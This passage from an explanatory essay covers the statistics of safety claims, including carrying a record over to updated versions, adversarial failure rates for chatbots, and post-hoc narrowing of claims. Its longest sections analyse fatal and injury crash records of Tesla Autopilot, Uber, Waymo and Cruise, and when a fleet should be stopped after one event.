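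How much an old version's record counts as evidence about a new version depends on the reason for thinking that the new one is at least as good. A bug fix usually helps, but some fixes introduce new bugs. Adding an independent safety device gives a stronger reason, because the new system should fail only in cases where the old one would have failed too. For example, a filter that can only block a chatbot's answers shouldn't cause any new harmful ones. It may cause new refusals, so this reasoning doesn't apply if a wrongful refusal also counts as a failure.

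Zhao and colleagues calculated the effect of an update on their driverless car after its 69 million miles without a death. To be 95% confident that the new version is also as safe as a human driver, the assessor needs the following:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is odd, since the old version needed only 69 million miles from the start. The explanation is that the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version met a very demanding safety target, and has only the weaker 80% belief about the new one. A much longer clean record for the old version would eventually make matters worse, because it would suggest that the old version was almost perfect, and in the worst case that is when the new version is worse.

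Language models have an advantage here because developers can keep the old prompts and run them again. The old answers may say little about a new model, but the prompts are still a good sample of what users ask. Williams and colleagues did this with about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. They later concluded that it might have been better to use only the most recent conversations, since the frequency of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next. (Changes to the models' hidden instructions may explain part of that variation.)

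A failure by the new version doesn't refute a claim about the old one. But if the company still advertises the old rate, it is claiming that the rate also holds for the new version, and the failure counts against that claim in the usual way.

### People who search for failures

An average failure rate doesn't measure how well a system resists people trying to make it fail, because they choose its inputs. Someone who sends only hard prompts to the chatbot in the example sees a failure rate of 1%, whatever the average is for everyone else. About 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one failure, and a program can make that many in minutes. If the attacker can find a prompt on which the chatbot fails half the time, two attempts will usually produce a failure.

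A successful attack, like any failure found by searching, is weak evidence about the failure rate in ordinary use, but it does refute a claim that nobody can make the chatbot fail in that way.

Attackers can also raise the average failure rate. Suppose one message in 100,000 comes from an attacker and one attack in ten works. Attacks alone then produce one failure per million messages. If somebody publishes a prompt that works, many others may copy it, so the failure itself can change the operational profile.

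A company can still make a failure-rate claim about attacks if it counts each whole attack as one trial. For example, it might claim that skilled testers with 40 hours each succeed less than 5% of the time. One success among 20 testers is no reason to reject that claim, because even a 5% success rate would give a 64% chance of at least one success. But real attackers learn from each other and keep the methods that work, so a rate measured with testers working separately may soon be out of date.

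### When "the conditions had changed" is an excuse

After a failure, a company may reply that its claim didn't cover the conditions at the time. This is fair if the company stated the limits beforehand. Salako and Muhammad advise assessors to define the conditions and the claim before anything else. One of their examples covers a particular software version driving in the city, by day and in dry weather, at junctions with traffic lights and at speeds of 10 to 15 metres per second. A failure at 16 metres per second doesn't count against a claim with those limits, though it may be a good reason to test at that speed.

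Williams and colleagues left out business customers and conversations with file attachments, among others, and said that their rates best represent the conversations that remained. A user who sees a failure after uploading a file hasn't found evidence against those rates.

The reply is weaker if the company advertised "one failure per million uses" without limits and mentioned long conversations only after one went wrong. Customers had good reason to think the claim covered long conversations. If these fail often enough to push the overall rate above one in a million, the original claim was false. The company can replace it with a claim about short conversations, but it should disclose the change.

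The new claim also has to be testable. Popper accepted changes that rescue a theory only if they make it easier to refute. A claim about "conversations of fewer than 50 messages" meets a similar standard, because anyone can collect such conversations and count the failures. A claim about "normal use" can't be tested this way if the company decides what was normal after seeing the answer.

The company also cannot support the new claim with the old trials alone. Suppose it had ten failures in a million uses, then excluded some feature of each one, such as a long conversation, a rare language or an odd format. The remaining uses contain no failures because the company chose the limits to exclude them, and the same method would also leave a much worse chatbot with no failures. To support "at most one in a million" within the new limits, the company would need about 3 million new uses without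 a failure.

A company that blames a failure on a change in its inputs can check whether they changed. If it says that hard prompts have become 100 times as common, it should be able to find the increase in its logs. If it does, the failure may not refute the old claim, but the company needs a new failure rate for the prompts people now send.

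## Single deaths and fleet mileage in the debate over driverless cars

In the United States, about one person dies in a road crash for every 100 million miles that people drive. The latest official estimate, from the road safety regulator NHTSA, is 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*). NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) gives 1.38 for 2021 and 1.10 for 2025.

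Driverless cars could be much more dangerous than human drivers and still go a long way without killing anyone. If a fleet caused deaths at three times the human rate per mile, it would have a 74% chance of driving 10 million miles without a death.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They found, as Zhao and colleagues report, that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers in 2013. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take much longer, because it requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

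These distances seemed out of reach in 2016, but by the end of June 2026, Waymo, an Alphabet company that runs robotaxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The calculation still matters for smaller fleets, and also for Waymo, because deaths have occurred during those miles.

### A death after 130 million miles and a death after 3 million

In May 2016, a Tesla drove into the side of a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The car was using Autopilot, a system that steers and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road. Tesla said this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles of driving with Autopilot, compared with one death every 94 million miles for all US vehicles.

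In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's test cars had driven about 2 million miles by the end of 2017, and probably about 3 million by the time of the crash.

| | Tesla Autopilot, 2016 | Uber test cars, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 130 million | about 3 million |
| US deaths per 100 million miles that year | 1.19 | 1.14 |
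| Expected deaths at that rate | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| Chance of at least one death | 79% | 3.4% |
| 95% interval for the fleet's own rate, per 100 million miles | 0.02 to 4.3 | 0.8 to 186 |

If Autopilot was exactly as safe as the average American driver, a death within 130 million miles was likely. So the crash was no evidence that Autopilot was worse. It was no evidence that Autopilot was better either, although Tesla's comparison of 130 million miles with 94 million suggested so. The interval runs from about 60 times better than human drivers to nearly four times worse, and a second death the next day would have cut Tesla's figure to 65 million miles per death. (There may already have been a second. A Tesla driver had died in China in January 2016, and his family said that Autopilot was on.)

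If Uber's cars were as safe as human drivers, they would have been very unlikely to kill anyone so soon. A tester would reject that hypothesis at the 5% level for any mileage below about 4.5 million, so the uncertainty about Uber's exact total makes no difference. The result is only just significant, though. The 95% interval, which allows 2.5% for error at each end, includes the human rate.

### Objections to the Uber calculation

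People calculated the death rate of Uber's fleet because somebody had died, not because they had chosen the fleet for a test before the crash. If ten companies had each driven 3 million miles as safely as human drivers, there would have been a 29% chance of at least one death across all ten fleets, and the company involved would have looked just as bad as Uber did.

The calculation also leaves out other companies' miles. Waymo's test cars had driven about 5 million miles on public roads by early 2018 without killing anyone. Adding those to Uber's 3 million raises the chance of at least one death at the human rate to about 9%, so the result is no longer significant at the 5% level.

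Someone deciding whether to allow driverless testing in general should count every company's miles, but someone deciding whether to let Uber continue has less reason to. Waymo's good record came from different software and safety procedures, so it is poor evidence that Uber's cars were safe. The 3.4% is still too low an estimate of how likely such news was.

Soon after the crash, The New York Times reported that Uber had been struggling to meet a target of 13 miles between interventions by its cars' human operators. Waymo's cars in California were averaging about 5,600 miles. The two companies may have counted interventions differently, but such a large gap is stronger evidence about the cars than a single death could be.

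Both the Tesla and the Uber also had a person behind the wheel whose job was to step in, so their records show how safely a person and a program drive together. Federal investigators found that Uber's operator had been looking at a phone. A robotaxi has no operator to get distracted or to catch the program's mistakes, so it is hard to infer its safety from either record.

The national death rate for human drivers may also be the wrong benchmark, because drivers used Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. If the right benchmark for those miles were half the national rate, the chance of at least one death in 130 million miles would be 54% instead of 79%, so the Tesla crash would still be unsurprising.

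### Waymo's record

Less serious crashes are far more common than deaths, so they show much sooner whether a fleet is safer than human drivers. Waymo publishes its crash counts beside the number it would expect from average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Its percentages and differences through June 2026 imply these totals:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
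|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals here are calculated from the crash counts and treat the human figures as exact, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's crash count. An error in the human benchmark could matter more. Even so, it is very hard to explain by chance why Waymo had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

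The most useful check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's cars were in 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). They were in 81% fewer crashes with nonfatal injuries per mile (95% interval 68% to 89%).

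The study uses independent methods but relies on Waymo for the mileage. No US rule requires companies to publish how far their driverless cars travel, and IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because the other companies released too little data. IIHS also found 41 comparable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, but nobody can tell whether Cruise's crash rate was high or low without knowing its mileage.

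Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been about 48% lower than the human rate.

### What the deaths alone show

Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light. A 27-year-old man died, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian while turning right. Another vehicle then hit the motorcyclist and drove off, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025).

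Neither crash suggests that the Waymo drove badly. But in its comparison, Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and classifies each by the worst injury anyone suffered. Both fatal crashes should therefore fall under "serious injury or worse". Waymo's figures imply two crashes in that category in the San Francisco area and one in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe.

Whether two fatal crashes are few or many depends on the unit. The national rate of 1.02 counts deaths per 100 million miles, while Waymo's record counts its vehicles in fatal crashes. On that measure, a collision between two human-driven cars adds two vehicles to the human total. Counting vehicles instead of crashes gives a much higher rate. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

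Teoh and colleagues provide a suitable benchmark, a rate per mile. Human drivers in the cities they studied were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles.

| Human benchmark per 100 million miles | Expected in 271.3 million miles | Chance of two or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 deaths | 2.8 | 48% |
| 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes | 6.0 | 6% |

Waymo's record looks ordinary when measured in the wrong unit. The right unit makes it look better than the human record, but not by enough to reject equal safety at the 5% level. If there was a third fatal crash in those miles, the p-value rises from 6% to 15%. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report deaths separately.

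That may soon change. With two fatal crashes, it takes about 286 million miles to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo (2026) says its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so they would have passed that distance within about a month of the June figures. A third fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 352 million miles.

The IIHS study found no fatal crashes, but that is weaker evidence than the count of two. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes in those 50 million miles, with a 33% chance of having none.

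Waymo also uses simulation to study fatal crashes without waiting for its own cars to be in them. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of a driver. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars avoid many of the mistakes that kill people now. The study can't show whether the cars make new fatal mistakes, because it began with crashes that humans had caused.

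### Disputes over the human benchmark

Most of the argument about Waymo's record concerns the human figures, since those depend on more choices than Waymo's do.

Other drivers cause most of Waymo's crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was injured or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and fault was mixed or unclear in only a handful. A fair comparison that leaves out crashes that weren't Waymo's fault must also leave out the same kind of crash from the human record. Counting every crash avoids legal arguments about blame, and it includes crashes where a car obeys the law but brakes so unpredictably that people run into it. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven ones, although the interval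 runs from 65% less to 3% more.

In October 2025, a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways took a wrong route onto one and stopped in a lane just past the entrance ramp. An SUV trying to go around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touches its car, because police databases don't count vehicles that weren't touched either. This makes the two records comparable, but it leaves out a type of harm that may be more common with robotaxis, since stopping in the wrong place is one of their typical mistakes.

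Driverless-car companies have had to report nearly every contact, while people often don't report their crashes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, cite an estimate that police never hear about 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries. The Waymo researchers raised the human injury rate to allow for this, which changed the estimated reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers, at 7.1 million miles, from 79% to 85%. The human rate is much less certain for minor crashes. In San Francisco, one estimate based on adjusted police records was 10 crashes per million miles, while another based on ride-hailing cars with sensors was 65.

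IIHS researchers instead read the reports on 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%. This method avoids guessing how many crashes people leave unreported, but it relies on judgement, and the researchers say it won't be practical as the number of crashes grows.

Some streets are more dangerous than others, so Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the areas where its cars drive most. The effect can be large. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, because they cover the whole urban area instead of the streets where Waymo drives most and don't add unreported crashes. The choice of benchmark changes the estimated reduction in injury crashes, but both estimates for the city are large,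 at 90% by Waymo's figures and 76% by those of Teoh and colleagues.

Nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS crashes were empty. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate however well the car drives. This can't explain the whole difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as the injury rate.

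The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A crash rate below that average shows that replacing typical driving with Waymo's would reduce crashes, but not that the cars drive as well as a careful, sober person. Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe". Researchers can't easily calculate a crash rate for sober drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive drunk.

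Critics also want more evaluations independent of Waymo. Quartz, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports complaints that much of the data comes from the company or its partners, that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance, and that there are still few severe crashes to count.

### New cities and freeways

An overall record can hide how little a company knows about each place. Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injuries in three of its cities, but the evidence behind that figure differs a lot:

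| City | Miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0 | under 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0 | 15% |

In Los Angeles, the absence of serious crashes is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo's cars have also had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but average drivers would have a fair chance of matching that record. One serious crash there would lower the measured reduction from 100% to about 47%. Crashes with any injury are better evidence for Atlanta, where their rate was already significantly below the human rate by March 2026.

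By mid-2026, Waymo had driven too little on freeways for any comparison, so its published reductions apply only to ordinary streets. This limit became important in November 2026, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, three Waymos had driven into a section of Route 101 closed for construction, and another had apparently tried to get past a police car holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures.

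None of this changed Waymo's injury statistics. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company said the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries and described the episodes as "largely isolated". Waymo nevertheless stopped driverless freeway rides in every city that had them, while continuing its service on ordinary streets.

The DMV acted on a finding that Waymo's cars kept entering active construction zones after the company was supposed to have fixed the problem. It didn't need to show that Waymo's overall crash rate was worse than the company said. Waymo had told federal regulators in June about more than a dozen earlier cases. This repeated failure is the kind of effect that Popper's rule requires, and it counts strongly against a claim that the corrective measures worked.

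Three cars entering the same closure are weaker evidence of a high failure rate than three separate incidents would be, because the cars probably made the same mistake for the same reason. But they are good evidence of a shared fault. Human drivers enter closed roads too, so a full comparison would need to count how many closures driverless cars and human drivers each encountered. Millions of safe miles on city streets don't provide that count, though the risk to workers inside a closure was clear without it.

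### Stopping a fleet after one event

A single death can be a good reason to stop a driverless fleet even if it doesn't refute the fleet's claimed death rate. When a human driver makes a fatal mistake, other drivers don't become more likely to make it. But the cars in a driverless fleet usually all run the same software, so they share any fault in it, and that fault will cause another crash whenever the same situation comes up.

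The Uber crash revealed such a fault. Federal investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before it hit her, but the software kept reclassifying her, and its design didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Engineers didn't need a death rate to see that every Uber test car had this problem. They would have had the same reason to stop testing if the crash had come after 300 million miles, even though the death rate would have looked excellent.

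Tesla's crash shows why looking only at the rate can be risky. One death in 130 million miles of driving was not unusual, and NHTSA closed its investigation in 2017 without finding a defect. In 2019, another Tesla using Autopilot drove under a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver.

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 after a flight-control system pushed its nose down. The FAA let the type keep flying, although it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A second MAX crashed in March 2019 because the same system had pushed its nose down, and 157 people died.

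Opponents of a shutdown argue that stopping a fleet leads to more deaths if the cars are safer than the drivers who would replace them. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent one crash with serious injuries or deaths every eight days. By that estimate, a six-week shutdown would lead to about five more such crashes. Waymo also cites a RAND study that compared releasing driverless cars once they are slightly safer than people with waiting until they are much safer. In the study's model, releasing them earlier prevented more harm.

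Both arguments can be right, because the decision depends on how much harm to expect from the suspected fault before it is repaired. Suppose a fatal crash suggests a fault that, if real, would cause ten more serious crashes in the next six weeks, while stopping the fleet would lead to five. If engineers think there is a 10% chance that the fault is real, they should expect one extra crash from continuing, so the fleet should keep driving. If they think the chance is 80%, they should expect eight, so the fleet should stop.

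By this calculation, a small fleet should be stopped sooner than a large one. Uber was still testing its cars, and there was no evidence that they prevented crashes, so taking them off the road made almost no immediate difference to safety. Judging by Waymo's record, shutting down its whole fleet would lead to more crashes. The estimate of five crashes assumes that passengers would switch to average human drivers, but some would take a train or stay at home, and a professional driver may be safer than average.

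A regulator can disrupt service less by restricting driverless cars only in the conditions where the fault appears. California did this with Waymo by closing freeways to its driverless cars while letting them keep operating in the city. Such a restriction makes sense only if investigators know which conditions those are. After an unexplained crash, they may have to stop every car for a few days to find out.

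Fixing one fault can also cause another. In 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi stopped on top of her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Teoh and colleagues name this and the Uber death as crashes that were enough to shut down driverless programmes. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have responded to the Cruise crash by making its own cars less likely to move after a collision. In November 2025, a teenager in Arizona got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes.
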